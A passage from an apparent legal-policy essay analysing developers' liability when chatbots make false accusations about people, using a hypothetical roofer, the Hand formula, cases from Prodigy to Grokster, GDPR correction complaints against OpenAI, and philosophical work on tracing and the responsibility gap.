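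The leading case is *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2019. A Facebook user had called Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, a corrupt oaf and a member of a fascist party. Austrian courts found the comment defamatory and asked how far an order against Facebook could go. The Court of Justice held that a national court may order a host to remove identical posts, whoever publishes them, as well as posts that convey essentially the same message in slightly different words. But the order must specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the accusation, so that the host can search with automated tools and does not have to assess each post itself.

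To comply with such an order, software has to scan every post. The court evidently did not regard this as general monitoring, because the software searches for one specific thing. An output filter for the roofer's name together with a mention of a fraud conviction would work in much the same way.

Equivalence is harder to judge with a language model. A Facebook user who repeats an insult often copies it, while a model writes a new sentence each time. A good classifier can recognise many rewordings, but it is less clear whether "customers should know about his legal history" counts as equivalent. If someone has to judge whether a sentence is equivalent, the order probably requires too much of an intermediary.

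This limit may not protect the developer. The ban on general monitoring applies to intermediaries, but LG München I treated Google as the author of its overviews, and a newspaper is reasonably expected to read everything it prints. The Munich court recalled that the BGH had refused to impose a general duty on search engines to check content, because such a duty could endanger their existence. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search engines impossible, but the court noted that Google had offered no evidence for this. A developer that relies on the burden of checking should therefore be ready to prove how large that burden would be.

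The Amsterdam order is broader than anything in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*. It protects everyone living in the Netherlands, not one named person, and xAI can hardly obey it without examining every request to edit a picture of a person. The judge called xAI an internet intermediary but did not mention the ban on general monitoring. The order is hard to reconcile with that ban if xAI is an intermediary. It makes more sense if the duty applies to what xAI's own system generates.

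Data protection law may also reduce the importance of the ban. Jahangir connects the Dutch case with *Russmedia*, a December 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice held that platforms cannot use the Digital Services Act's exemptions to escape their duties under data protection law. The Amsterdam judgment does not cite *Russmedia*, but it bans undressing images partly because they involve the unlawful use of personal data.

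American law has nothing quite like a stay-down duty for intimate images. According to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*, the FTC encourages platforms to use hashing, in which software computes a short code from an image and compares it with the codes of other images. Hashing helps catch copies of a known picture, but it won't reliably catch a new fake that a model generates from the same photograph.

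### Evidence that companies remove too much

Companies are likely to remove more lawful material when deadlines are stricter and duties are wider. The Take It Down Act adds to this risk because a platform can be fined for leaving up an unlawful image but cannot be sued for removing a lawful one in good faith. Removal is therefore the safer choice whenever an employee is unsure. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls the law "a weapon of mass censorship". That was a prediction made before anyone had enforced the law, and the Act softens the threat a little by penalising only a failure to "reasonably comply".

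The best measurements come from copyright. In their 2016 study *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a random sample of automated takedown requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. Nearly 30% were of questionable validity, and about 4% targeted material that plainly wasn't the work in question. These figures don't show how often companies comply with bad requests.

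A small experiment came closer to measuring that. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom put a text by Multatuli, a writer who died in 1887, on the services of ten internet providers, then complained in the name of an invented copyright owner. Seven removed the text, although its copyright had expired long before. Ten providers are too few for a precise estimate, and the experiment is old, but the result is still rather discouraging because the complaint was so easy to check.

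Nobody seems to have run a similar test on chatbots, though it would not be difficult. Researchers could complain to AI companies about true statements about consenting volunteers, then measure how often each chatbot still made them. Until then, the blocked names in ChatGPT are the clearest sign that AI companies also remove too much when removal is easy.

### The Hand formula

Deadlines and stay-down duties do not determine how much money a developer should spend. Several rules already discussed leave that question open, including the BGH's test of what is possible and reasonable and the supposed exception for words that an owner could remove only at great expense. American negligence law has a well-known way to answer it.

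In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sank. The employee who should have been aboard had been away for 21 hours. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the seriousness of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if it omits a precaution when

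B < P × L

A company has a duty to take a precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. In the roofer's case, a filter costs $5,000 a year, including the staff who check his complaint and test the result. The filter prevents 190 of the 200 false answers, and so $190,000 of harm, which means the developer clearly has a duty to use it.

That leaves ten false answers and $10,000 of harm. Suppose the developer could prevent these only by retraining the model without the newspaper article, at a cost of $50 million. It isn't obligated to retrain the model, since it would be spending $5,000 for every dollar of harm it prevented.

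The burden of a correction should include the losses it imposes on other people. Suppose each harmless answer about the roofer is worth $5 to the customer who asks. The classifier blocks 98 of them, which adds $490 to its cost. Blocking his name would stop all 9,800, a loss of $49,000. The developer should use the classifier, because blocking the name instead would prevent only $10,000 more harm and lose another $48,510 of useful answers. If the developer considered the name block alone, it would seem required, since it would prevent $200,000 of harm.

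The formula can test for negligence but not for actual malice. It also requires someone to put a price on harm. This is feasible for a roofer who loses jobs, even if he cannot prove which ones. It is far less suitable for someone who finds a sexual image of herself online, and the Amsterdam judge did not attempt it.

### Ten thousand roofers

The calculation changes if the model makes similar accusations against many people. Suppose it accuses 10,000 people, each of whom still loses $10,000 a year after filtering, for a total of $100 million a year. If one retraining costing $50 million would prevent all of that harm, the developer owes the retraining, though it did not owe it to the roofer alone.

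This depends on how well the retraining works. If it prevented less than half of the remaining harm, it would cost more than it saved in its first year. A developer could reasonably dispute the figure, because unlearning and retraining both work poorly on accusations that a model invents.

Whether the developer did enough also depends on what else it could have done. Suppose a second classifier costs $20 million and prevents $80 million of harm by catching 80% of the false answers that the first one misses. Only $20 million of harm then remains, so the developer is no longer obliged to spend $50 million on retraining. Judges should therefore start with the cheapest effective correction and then consider how much more harm each additional one would prevent.

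A court that hears only the roofer's claim may compare the $50 million cost of prevention with the roofer's $10,000 loss and find that the developer was careful. That judgment looks sensible on its own, but if courts reason the same way about all 10,000 claimants, the developer wins every case and $100 million of preventable harm remains.

Hand's formula allows a court to count more than the claimant's loss. A precaution often protects many people, and American courts judging a product's design commonly compare the cost of a safer design with the danger to everyone who uses the product. A judge could treat retraining the same way. Evidence would be hard to get, because the roofer does not know that the other 9,999 people exist. He would have to ask the developer for its complaint records and test results, and persuade the court that they are relevant to a case about one man.

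Collective actions can let a court consider harm to many people at once. In the Dutch case, the judge allowed Offlimits to sue on behalf of people it did not have to name, under lighter rules that applied partly because it sought no damages. An organisation for tradespeople might try something similar against a chatbot's developer. But libel claims are harder to combine than claims over undressing images, because each accusation may be true or false for different reasons, and someone has to check every one.

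If the developer were liable even without negligence, it would have to weigh the compensation it owed against the cost of retraining. Compensating everyone for the remaining harm from false answers would cost $100 million a year, so it would spend $50 million on retraining to avoid that. But this works only if most victims claim. If one in ten does, the developer pays $10 million and has no financial reason to retrain. Many victims will not know what the chatbot has told their customers, and few people will hire a lawyer to recover $10,000.

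## Whether the rule rewards systems that are hard to correct

Hand's formula uses the cost of correcting the developer's system as it stands, but that cost depends largely on how the developer designed the system. If a developer owes nothing for harm it was unable to prevent, it might save money by building a system it cannot correct.

### Two designs

Suppose a developer expects 1,000 justified complaints a year, each from someone with the same losses as the roofer. If it runs the model on its own computers and filters the answers, the filters cost $5,000 per complaint, or $5 million a year. The false answers that get through cause $10 million of harm, for which the developer pays compensation. If it instead releases the model in a form that it can neither filter nor correct afterwards, it spends nothing on filters, and the false answers cause $200 million of harm.

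| Design | Spending on filters | Harm from false answers | Developer pays, if inability is an excuse | Developer pays, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctable | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Uncorrectable | $0 | $200 million | $0 | $200 million |

If being unable to correct a model excuses its developer from liability, the developer saves $15 million a year by choosing the uncorrectable design, and the model does $190 million more harm. Without that excuse, the same choice costs the developer an extra $185 million.

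The result depends heavily on how confident the developer is that the excuse will work. With a 10% chance that the courts reject it, the uncorrectable design costs an average of $20 million a year, which is more than $15 million. The developer would have to be more than 92.5% sure of the excuse for that design to save money. The excuse therefore does much less damage if developers doubt it will work than if the law is settled in its favor.

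The table also assumes that every victim claims compensation. If only one in 50 does, the uncorrectable design costs the developer $4 million even when no court accepts the excuse, while the correctable one costs $5.2 million, nearly all of it for filters. The uncorrectable design is cheaper whenever fewer than about one victim in 38 claims. Abolishing the excuse would not change this, because the developer is relying on people not to sue.

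It matters less whether the careful developer must pay for the remaining $10 million. If reasonable care were a full defence, the developer's costs would fall to $5 million, which is still more than nothing. Finally, the table's least realistic assumption is probably that both designs sell equally well.

### Liability for moderating

American courts faced a version of this problem in the 1990s. Prodigy was an online service with at least two million subscribers, who posted about 60,000 messages a day on its bulletin boards. Anonymous posts on its finance board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of criminal fraud.

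Prodigy advertised itself as a family-oriented service. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and its contracted "board leaders" could delete posts that broke its rules. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, with greater liability than services that did not exercise such control. Its rival CompuServe had won an earlier case, *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), because it had little or no editorial control over a newsletter on one of its forums.

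But an independent company had contracted to review, edit and delete the contents of CompuServe's forum under standards that CompuServe set. CompuServe lacked control partly because it had hired another company to exercise it, and it did better in court than the company that did its own editing.

Prodigy's case raised the fear that other networks would stop moderating. Ain replied that this fear "incorrectly presumes that the market will refuse to compensate a network" for its extra control and risk. He may have been right about Prodigy's customers, since families had a reason to prefer a moderated service. But part of their payment would have covered a legal risk that Prodigy faced because it moderated its boards.

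Congress passed section 230 the following year, partly to undo this decision. In *Kenneth M. Zeran v. America Online, Incorporated*, Chief Judge Wilkinson (1997) had to decide whether section 230's immunity still applied after someone had complained to the service about a post. Six days after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person had posted an advertisement on AOL for T-shirts that joked about the bombing. The advertisement gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. AOL promised Zeran that it would remove the post, but more appeared, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

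Wilkinson held that section 230 barred Zeran's claim, partly because of the incentives that liability after notice would create. Services would remove too much, as *Godfrey* encouraged hosts to do. They would also have a reason not to look for problems themselves, because investigating and screening posts "would only lead to notice of potentially defamatory material more frequently".

This reasoning identifies a real defect in the rule on notice, but immunity has a serious drawback. Under complete immunity, neither developer in the example of the two designs would pay compensation. The law would no longer favour the uncorrectable design, but the developer with filters could save $5 million by switching them off.

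Wilkinson stressed that whoever wrote the posts remained responsible, but Zeran said that AOL had kept such poor records of its users that nobody could identify that person. The court answered in a footnote that the appeal did not raise the issue. If Zeran was right, AOL's own record-keeping had prevented him from suing the only other possible defendant.

### Napster and its index

Section 230 does not cover copyright, so the music industry could test the rule on notice against song-sharing services. Napster's users copied files directly from each other's computers, but Napster ran an index of what was available. In 2001 the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court held that the record companies would probably succeed against it. Napster knew of specific infringing files and could have blocked access to them, but had not. Because it also profited from the infringement, it had to police the index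 as fully as it could.

A lower court then ordered Napster to block songs once the record companies had identified them. Users got around the first filter by renaming files. When Napster described its difficulties to the judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, she replied, "You created this monster, you figure it out," according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

Napster switched to a filter that identified recordings by their sound, and suspended file transfers while installing it. On 11 July 2001 Judge Patel ordered Napster to keep them suspended. Stereophile's *Last Gasp for Napster?* reports that the filter was blocking 99.4% of the material and that the judge found this insufficient. Pinsent Masons' *Napster ordered not to restart services* says that Napster claimed a success rate of over 99% and that the judge wanted 100%.

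Napster's lawyer also gave a much lower error rate of 0.02%, based on 174 copyrighted titles among 950,000 files. The two figures may have used different totals, since 174 missed songs are 0.02% of all 950,000 files but would be a 0.6% failure rate if the filter had to stop about 29,000 files. Either way, the filter performed far better than the classifier in the roofer's case, which misses 5% of false answers.

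Judge Robert Beezer (2002), in *A&M Records v. Napster*, upheld the order for the Ninth Circuit. He explained that zero tolerance applied only to songs the record companies had identified, and that Napster had to do "everything feasible" to block them. This standard was softer than Patel's, but the result was the same. Napster lost its whole service because it could be corrected, at least while the order lasted. That loss is a far stronger incentive than the $15 million in the table.

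Napster had argued that its duty to police was limited by "the system's current architecture" and did not require it to install a new kind of filter. Beezer rejected this argument on the fairly narrow ground that the new filter still searched files listed in the index, so it only made better use of a power Napster already had. He did not say that a company with no index must build one.

### Grokster and the missing index

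Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that worked without a central index. Requests and files passed between users' computers without needing to go through a server run by either company. The record and film companies notified them of 8 million copyrighted files that people could obtain with the software, but Grokster and StreamCast could not block the transfers.

They won in the lower courts. According to Internet Library, a collection of case summaries, the Ninth Circuit held in 2004 that they did not know of infringements at a time when they could do anything about them. They also could not supervise their users. StreamCast could still alter the software it distributed, but its position was otherwise close to that of a developer that has published its weights. At this stage, their inability to intervene excused them almost completely.

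The US Supreme Court reversed this in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), an opinion reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. Justice David Souter held that a company is liable if its words or actions show that it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright. There was plenty of evidence that StreamCast had this aim. It had told advertisers that it was similar to Napster and had planned to attract Napster's users if a court closed that service. Its chief technology officer wrote that the goal was to "get in trouble with the law and get sued", because this was the best way to get publicity.

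Souter also treated the companies' failure to develop filters as evidence that they meant to help people infringe. StreamCast had refused another company's offer to help monitor infringement, and it had blocked the network addresses of people it suspected of monitoring.

A footnote limits this part of the judgment. According to a headnote that SCOTUSblog (2009) reproduces, a court cannot find contributory infringement "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement" if the product also has substantial lawful uses. The court needs other evidence of intent. So a company that released the same software, with no advertisements aimed at Napster's users and no incriminating emails, might well have won.

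The footnote is easier to defend because there are other reasons to decentralise a network. Souter noted that such networks need no costly central server, can deliver files faster and keep working when one computer fails. Universities and government agencies used them too. A rule that treated every missing control as a sign of bad intent would have covered these networks as well. But under the rule the court chose, a company that keeps quiet about its intentions still gets most of the benefit of giving up control.

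### Aimster and Tornado Cash

Aimster, another file-sharing service, encrypted its users' exchanges and argued that it therefore could not know what they were copying. In 2003 Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit rejected this argument, holding that a company that deliberately avoids knowing what its users do has the same legal responsibility as one that knows. He accepted that encryption can protect privacy, but Aimster's tutorial had shown users how to swap copyrighted songs, and the company had offered no evidence that anyone used the service lawfully.

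Posner also thought that a service with substantial infringing use should have to show that preventing it would be disproportionately costly. American copyright law has since moved away from that approach, most recently in *Cox v. Sony*. Wilful blindness remains an important way of proving actual malice in libel.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) produced the opposite result. Tornado Cash is software that mixes cryptocurrency deposits to hide where they came from. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up the power to change its main programs, with the help of more than a thousand volunteers. Two years later, the US Treasury sanctioned it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money, and six users sued.

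The Fifth Circuit ruled for them. The sanctions law allowed the Treasury to block property in which foreigners had an interest, and the court held that property must be something a person can own. Nobody could own the unchangeable programs, because nobody could alter them, remove them or stop others from using them. The court did not have to ask why the developers had given up control. Its decision shows that software can fall outside a law because nobody controls it any longer. However, the court was interpreting a statute about property, so the decision does not show that the developers would escape a claim for damages.

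Aimster lost and the Tornado Cash users won largely because Aimster's liability depended on knowledge, while *Van Loon* depended on present control. The law has long treated deliberate ignorance as a form of knowledge, but the *Van Loon* court had no similar way to treat someone who had deliberately given up control as still having it.

The rule on notice requires both knowledge and the power to act. Under *Harte-Hanks*, a developer would probably gain little by leaving the roofer's letter unread. But if the developer has made its model impossible to correct, none of these cases clearly allows a court to treat the developer as able to correct it. *Grokster* comes closest, but liability there required evidence of an unlawful purpose, and few developers intend their models to libel people.

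### How intervention can create evidence

Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, apply this history to language models. They warn that companies that "put their head in the sand" may be immune under section 230, while those that intervene to improve their models may lose immunity.

They describe a system that copies passages from the web word for word, including one that encourages suicide. Its developer might be immune from liability because somebody else wrote the passage. If the developer trains the model to avoid such passages and write its own answer, the answer is no longer a third party's text, and the developer risks liability for whatever the training fails to prevent. This resembles Prodigy's position, because trying to improve the content makes the company more responsible for it.

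The law may therefore push developers towards systems that only quote. This might be better for the roofer, because such a system cannot invent a conviction. But quotations can mislead too. Henderson and colleagues mention a system that, when asked what to do during a seizure, answered with a medical website's list of things *not* to do.

The source of the training data creates a similar problem. Developers can pay contractors to write good answers for a model to learn from, or rely on ratings from ordinary users. Contractors' answers are safer because users can manipulate ratings, but using them makes the company look more like the author of what the model writes.

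If the developer trains its model to stop accusing tradespeople of fraud, a claimant can also use that training as evidence that the developer knew about the problem. It would be odd to hold the training against the developer if it mostly worked.

### The incentive not to investigate

A developer could keep its model fully correctable and still avoid looking for errors. Suppose a test in January would reveal the false accusation against the roofer. If nobody finds the error sooner, the roofer will complain at the end of June. Suppose also that the developer is liable only for false answers the model gives after the developer learns of the error, and that a filter costs $5,000 no matter when it is installed.

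If the developer tests, it pays $5,000 for the filter and $10,000 for the false answers that get through during the year, a total of $15,000. If it waits for the complaint, it pays $5,000 for the filter and $5,000 for the false answers in the second half of the year, a total of $10,000. By not testing, the developer saves $5,000 plus the cost of the test. The roofer loses $105,000 instead of $10,000 and can recover only $5,000.

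In practice the developer may save more, because many victims never complain. Henderson and colleagues fear that developers will avoid "inquiring into what their model says or why" if liability requires recklessness or worse. They also warn that developers may deliberately keep their systems hard to understand, so that nobody can prove the state of mind the law requires.

The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly solves this. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that Henderson and colleagues quote, defendants are wilfully blind only if they believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Blocking people who monitor the network, as StreamCast did, looks like such a step. Failing to test a model on one roofer's name does not look like one, because the developer knows only that its model sometimes invents accusations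 against people and has no particular reason to suspect an error about him.

Courts could decide that this general knowledge is enough for liability, although the court in *Walters v. OpenAI* decided it was not. Henderson and colleagues note that accepting it would weaken the incentive to stay ignorant, because every developer already has it. But careful developers could then be liable for accusations that no reasonable amount of testing would have found.

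A negligence standard gives developers a better reason to test, because the roofer can argue that a careful developer would have looked for such errors, and a developer with no test results will struggle to answer him. Developers therefore have the strongest incentive to stay ignorant when the claimant must prove actual malice, or when liability begins only after specific notice.

A developer can also protect itself in ways that leave the model easy to correct but no more accurate. It can add more warnings against relying on the model's answers, or make the model say only pleasant things about people. Henderson and colleagues point out that a model that says only pleasant things could conceal true information about a sexual predator.

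### Why developers usually want control

Most developers have strong commercial reasons to keep control of their models. The chatbot with 500 million users receives 50,000 complaints a year. Even if every complaint were as costly as the roofer's, filters and compensation would cost $750 million a year, or $1.50 per user. Even if an uncorrectable design were certain to excuse the developer from these costs, it would choose the correctable one if being able to fix the chatbot earned it more than $1.50 a year from the average user.

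The market would probably discourage companies from making a paid service hard to correct. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic update within days because it ran the model itself. A company that gave up this power to avoid libel claims would also be unable to repair a security flaw or stop the model from giving dangerous advice. Business customers would be unlikely to pay much for a product its supplier could not fix. Ain's confidence in the market is more convincing here than it was for Prodigy, because these customers would be paying for a product that works, with protection against libel as a side effect.

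A company also cannot easily make a hosted chatbot uncorrectable, because it can always filter the chatbot's answers. The closest real equivalent to the uncorrectable design is a model with published weights, but a company such as Moonshot still controls the copy it runs. Publishing weights also helps a developer attract users who want to adapt a model or keep their data on their own computers, so the decision alone is weak evidence that the developer wants to avoid liability.

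Many corrections are difficult for reasons that nobody chose. Unlearning often fails because knowledge is spread through the model's weights, and developers did not arrange it that way to prevent corrections. Safety measures can also interfere with each other. Henderson and colleagues note that training a model on human feedback generally makes it safer but also makes it worse at judging how likely its answers are to be right. That makes it harder to have the model refuse when it is only guessing. A developer could have both problems after doing everything a careful engineer would recommend.

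The lawsuits over Google's AI tools, ChatGPT and Grok described earlier have produced no direct evidence that a developer made a model hard to correct in order to avoid liability. Henderson and colleagues infer from the legal rules that developers might do this. The inference is reasonable, given how well decentralisation worked for Grokster in the lower courts, but it does not show that any developer has.

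The lack of evidence is not very reassuring either. The most damaging facts about StreamCast came from internal documents that the film and record companies obtained during the lawsuit. *Starbuck v. Google* had only reached a ruling on the pleadings in July 2026, and the Munich and Amsterdam proceedings sought quick orders without a long search through company files. The public evidence so far mostly points the other way. When people such as Brian Hood complained, OpenAI did not argue that its model was beyond correction, and ChatGPT stopped mentioning them altogether.

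## How to judge a developer who says it cannot correct the model

OpenAI did say it was unable to help when someone asked it to correct an output rather than block it. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, noyb's founder, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had repeatedly got his birthday wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying it had no way to do so. It could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but only by blocking everything else about him too.

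The next complaint concerned a much more harmful error than a wrong birthday. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) describes how Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received 21 years in prison. The invented story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town.

Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 5 requires data about identifiable people to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is not. Article 16 gives people a right to correction. noyb argues that blocking an answer is not enough, because the false information stays in the system and the GDPR also covers data that a company does not disclose.

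### What regulators and courts have decided

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, faced the same problem a year before Schrems complained. In March 2023 it temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of Italians' data, and in April it set conditions for lifting the restriction. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), OpenAI had to give people in Italy a way to get false data about them corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that it was still researching how to correct such data, but that people could send it requests.

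In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for other breaches, including its failure to check users' ages, but did not rule on accuracy. It considered the accuracy breach to be continuing, and the Irish regulator had been responsible for continuing breaches since February 2024, when OpenAI gained a recognised base in Ireland. The file on accuracy therefore went to the Irish regulator. *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) lists accuracy among the violations, which is easy to mistake for a ruling by the Garante.

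A court in Rome annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). It held that the whole case should have gone to Ireland, so it never considered whether OpenAI had broken the rules. Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, in *Establish, Then Escape?*, find the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warn of a gap in enforcement around product launches.

The Irish regulator now has both of noyb's complaints. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that Schrems's complaint reached a complaint-handling unit there in January 2025. Holmen's was still pending about twenty months after noyb filed it. None of these proceedings has determined whether "we cannot correct it" is a defence.

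The closest thing to an answer comes from a May 2024 report by a task force of European regulators. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the task force took the view that technical difficulty does not relieve a company of the duty of accuracy. The same work leaves open whether a filter can satisfy that duty or the model itself has to be accurate.

Whether blocking a wrong answer is legally enough may depend on whether the model's weights contain personal data. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that they do not, because training turns text into fragments of words and abstract numbers. If that is right, the wrong birthday exists only in the answers, and blocking it there deals with everything the law covers. Binns and Edwards (2024) reply in *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* that computers store all data as numbers, and that encrypted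 text is still personal data when held by a company that has the key. They concede that a sentence built from patterns about other people may not refer to anybody real, but that would hardly help a developer against the roofer, because his customers ask about him by name.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) points out that a legal right to correction assumes that somebody can locate the error, which is rarely true of a chatbot's answers.

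### Four questions about a plea of inability

A judge or regulator could test such a plea by asking four questions in order.

1. Is the inability real?
2. When the developer designed or released the model, could it have foreseen the inability and the kind of harm that would follow?
3. Was a design that it could correct available at a reasonable cost?
4. Did it have a good reason to reject that design?

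The order saves work, because nobody needs to examine the design history of a model whose developer could have stopped the answer all along.

OpenAI's reply to Schrems that it could not correct his date of birth may fail. By its own account, it could stop ChatGPT from talking about him, so at most it could not correct the date without blocking other information about him. Even that is doubtful, because a filter for his name together with a date of birth would have left nearly everything else about him available. In Holmen's case, the false story stopped once ChatGPT began searching the web for information about people, although nobody had corrected that one fact. "Cannot" in these cases seems to mean that one method does not work. A court should therefore ask which methods the developer tried, on which copies of the model, and how many answers it tested afterwards.

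It is easier to prove that a developer foresaw errors. OpenAI told the Garante that it had warned users about inaccurate answers since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Companies use such warnings as a defence, but they also show that the company expected the errors.

Whether a developer could have chosen a correctable design depends on when it built the model. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that developers cannot add the unlearning methods then under discussion to an existing system, and would have to redesign the whole process of building the model. This supports a developer who says it cannot correct a finished model, but it also means that the decision that mattered came before training. A developer in 2022 had few such methods to choose from. One that starts training now can at least consider setting aside weights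 that can be removed later, though researchers have so far tested this only in small models. A developer's claim that it cannot correct its model should therefore become less convincing with each new model.

The best evidence of why a developer rejected a design is what it wrote down at the time. The Volokh Conspiracy's *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies* notes that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 discussed hate speech, self-harm and illegal content, but never mentioned libel, defamation or reputation. Volokh cites a California case in which a manufacturer's failure to consider a type of injury counted as evidence of a defective design. A developer that weighed the risk and made a debatable choice is in a better position than one that never considered it.

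### Why an earlier choice can matter

The philosophical case for excusing inability is that "ought implies can", meaning nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. If a developer really can't remove an accusation from its model's weights, there is no point in telling it that it ought to.

The principle excuses less than it appears to. Suppose a man borrows a ladder, promises to return it on Friday and burns it on Thursday. He can't return it on Friday, but he could have chosen not to burn it, and he can still pay for a new one. Similarly, a developer that cannot correct its model may have been wrong to build it that way, and can usually still pay compensation.

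Philosophers call this way of looking back *tracing*. It holds a person responsible for something outside their control because of an earlier choice they did control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza made it part of an influential theory of moral responsibility in 1998. *The Truth about Tracing* (Fischer and Tognazzini, 2009) gives the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian on the way home. His reflexes are too slow to avoid the accident, but he is still responsible because he chose to drink and should have known what might happen.

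Manuel Vargas found a weakness in this. In his best-known example, a fifteen-year-old named Jeff deliberately makes himself obnoxious because he thinks girls like it. It works, and the habit sticks. Many years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees cruelly without giving it a thought. Most people would blame him. But if he can no longer help being like this, the blame has to be traced to his choice at fifteen, when he could not have foreseen the dismissals. In *The Trouble with Tracing*, Vargas (2005) concludes that philosophers must give up tracing, revise the knowledge requirement for responsibility, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

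Fischer and Tognazzini answer that it is enough that Jeff could have foreseen treating some people badly. He did not need to foresee the dismissals. They also doubt that he had lost control of his behaviour, since even a very rude person can usually hold back. Similarly, we can ask whether a developer really is unable to correct its model.

Their answer works well for AI developers, up to a point. No developer could have predicted that its model would accuse this roofer of fraud, but it could have predicted that the model would accuse somebody of something. However, a vague enough description makes everything foreseeable, since any company that releases a product can foresee that "some harm to someone" may follow. A sensible limit is that the description must be specific enough to suggest a precaution, as "invented crimes attributed to named people" suggests tests, a complaint form and a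 filter. The time between the choice and the harm also matters. Jeff's cruelty came decades after his choice, while a chatbot may make its first false accusation on the day of its release, which makes its developer more like Dan.

Courts may not need tracing. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) reports Matt King's view that recklessness or negligence fully explains these cases. On that view, Dan did wrong when he drank without making sure that he would not drive, and the accident was the result. This reasoning is familiar in law, where the owner of a car with worn brakes is negligent in driving it, even if he brakes as hard as he can when a child runs into the road.

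### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would create a "responsibility gap". The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, so people can fairly blame the maker when it goes wrong. A machine that learns from experience may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted or prevented. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame either of them, so there would be nobody to hold responsible.

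One reply is that the maker released the machine knowing that it could not predict the machine's behavior. Another is that the law often makes people pay without blaming them. For example, an employer pays for a careless driver's accident even if it chose and trained the driver well. Chatbots also fit Matthias's description less closely than they seem to, because their weights usually stay fixed between updates, so the developer can test the finished model with thousands of questions before release. Some gap may remain where a careful developer tested thoroughly and the model still produced a strange accusation. In that case, the only question is who should bear the loss.

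California has stopped defendants from relying on this gap in court. Its Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff", according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026). They may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) presents the law as a simple guardrail. The law firm Baker Botts calls it "narrow but targeted", which seems right.

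In the roofer's case, the developer could not defend itself by saying that the model made up the conviction on its own. It could still argue that no careful developer would have foreseen the accusation, or that the newspaper was partly to blame. The statute does not mention a plea that the developer could not correct the model. Evidence that the developer tried three methods and tested each should be admissible, because it concerns the developer's own care. Merely stating that the model kept repeating the accusation comes close to the forbidden defence. The roofer must still prove his libel claim.

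### Four possible rules

Almost any rule would make a developer liable for ignoring a valid complaint when a filter that was easy to add would have fixed the problem. The disagreement is about whether a developer is liable for answers it can no longer stop.

The rule that inability excuses a developer is most convincing when the developer never had a real choice. Suppose a university laboratory published a small model in 2019 for research on grammar, and a stranger later turned it into a chatbot. It would be unfair to hold the laboratory liable for what the chatbot says about roofers. An English judge used similar reasoning in *Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica* (2009), which Binns and Edwards describe. Google's search results had attached words like "scam" to a company's services. Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher even after it had been notified, partly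 because it could block a particular web address but had no simple way to keep the words from returning.

Binns and Edwards doubt that the case is a good precedent today, because judges no longer treat an algorithm as beyond its owner's control. The main objection to excusing inability is that the more control a company gives up, the better its excuse becomes, as the lower court rulings in *Grokster* illustrated.

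**Fault lies in the earlier design or release.** Under American product law, a design is generally defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Volokh applies this test to libel by analogy and suggests alternatives. A chatbot could avoid quotation marks if its quotations are usually invented, and it could check its own accusations. When he asked GPT-4 for law professors with criminal convictions, it mentioned plagiarism allegations against a real professor, then withdrew them as soon as he asked for more detail. Software could send that second question automatically before showing the first answer.

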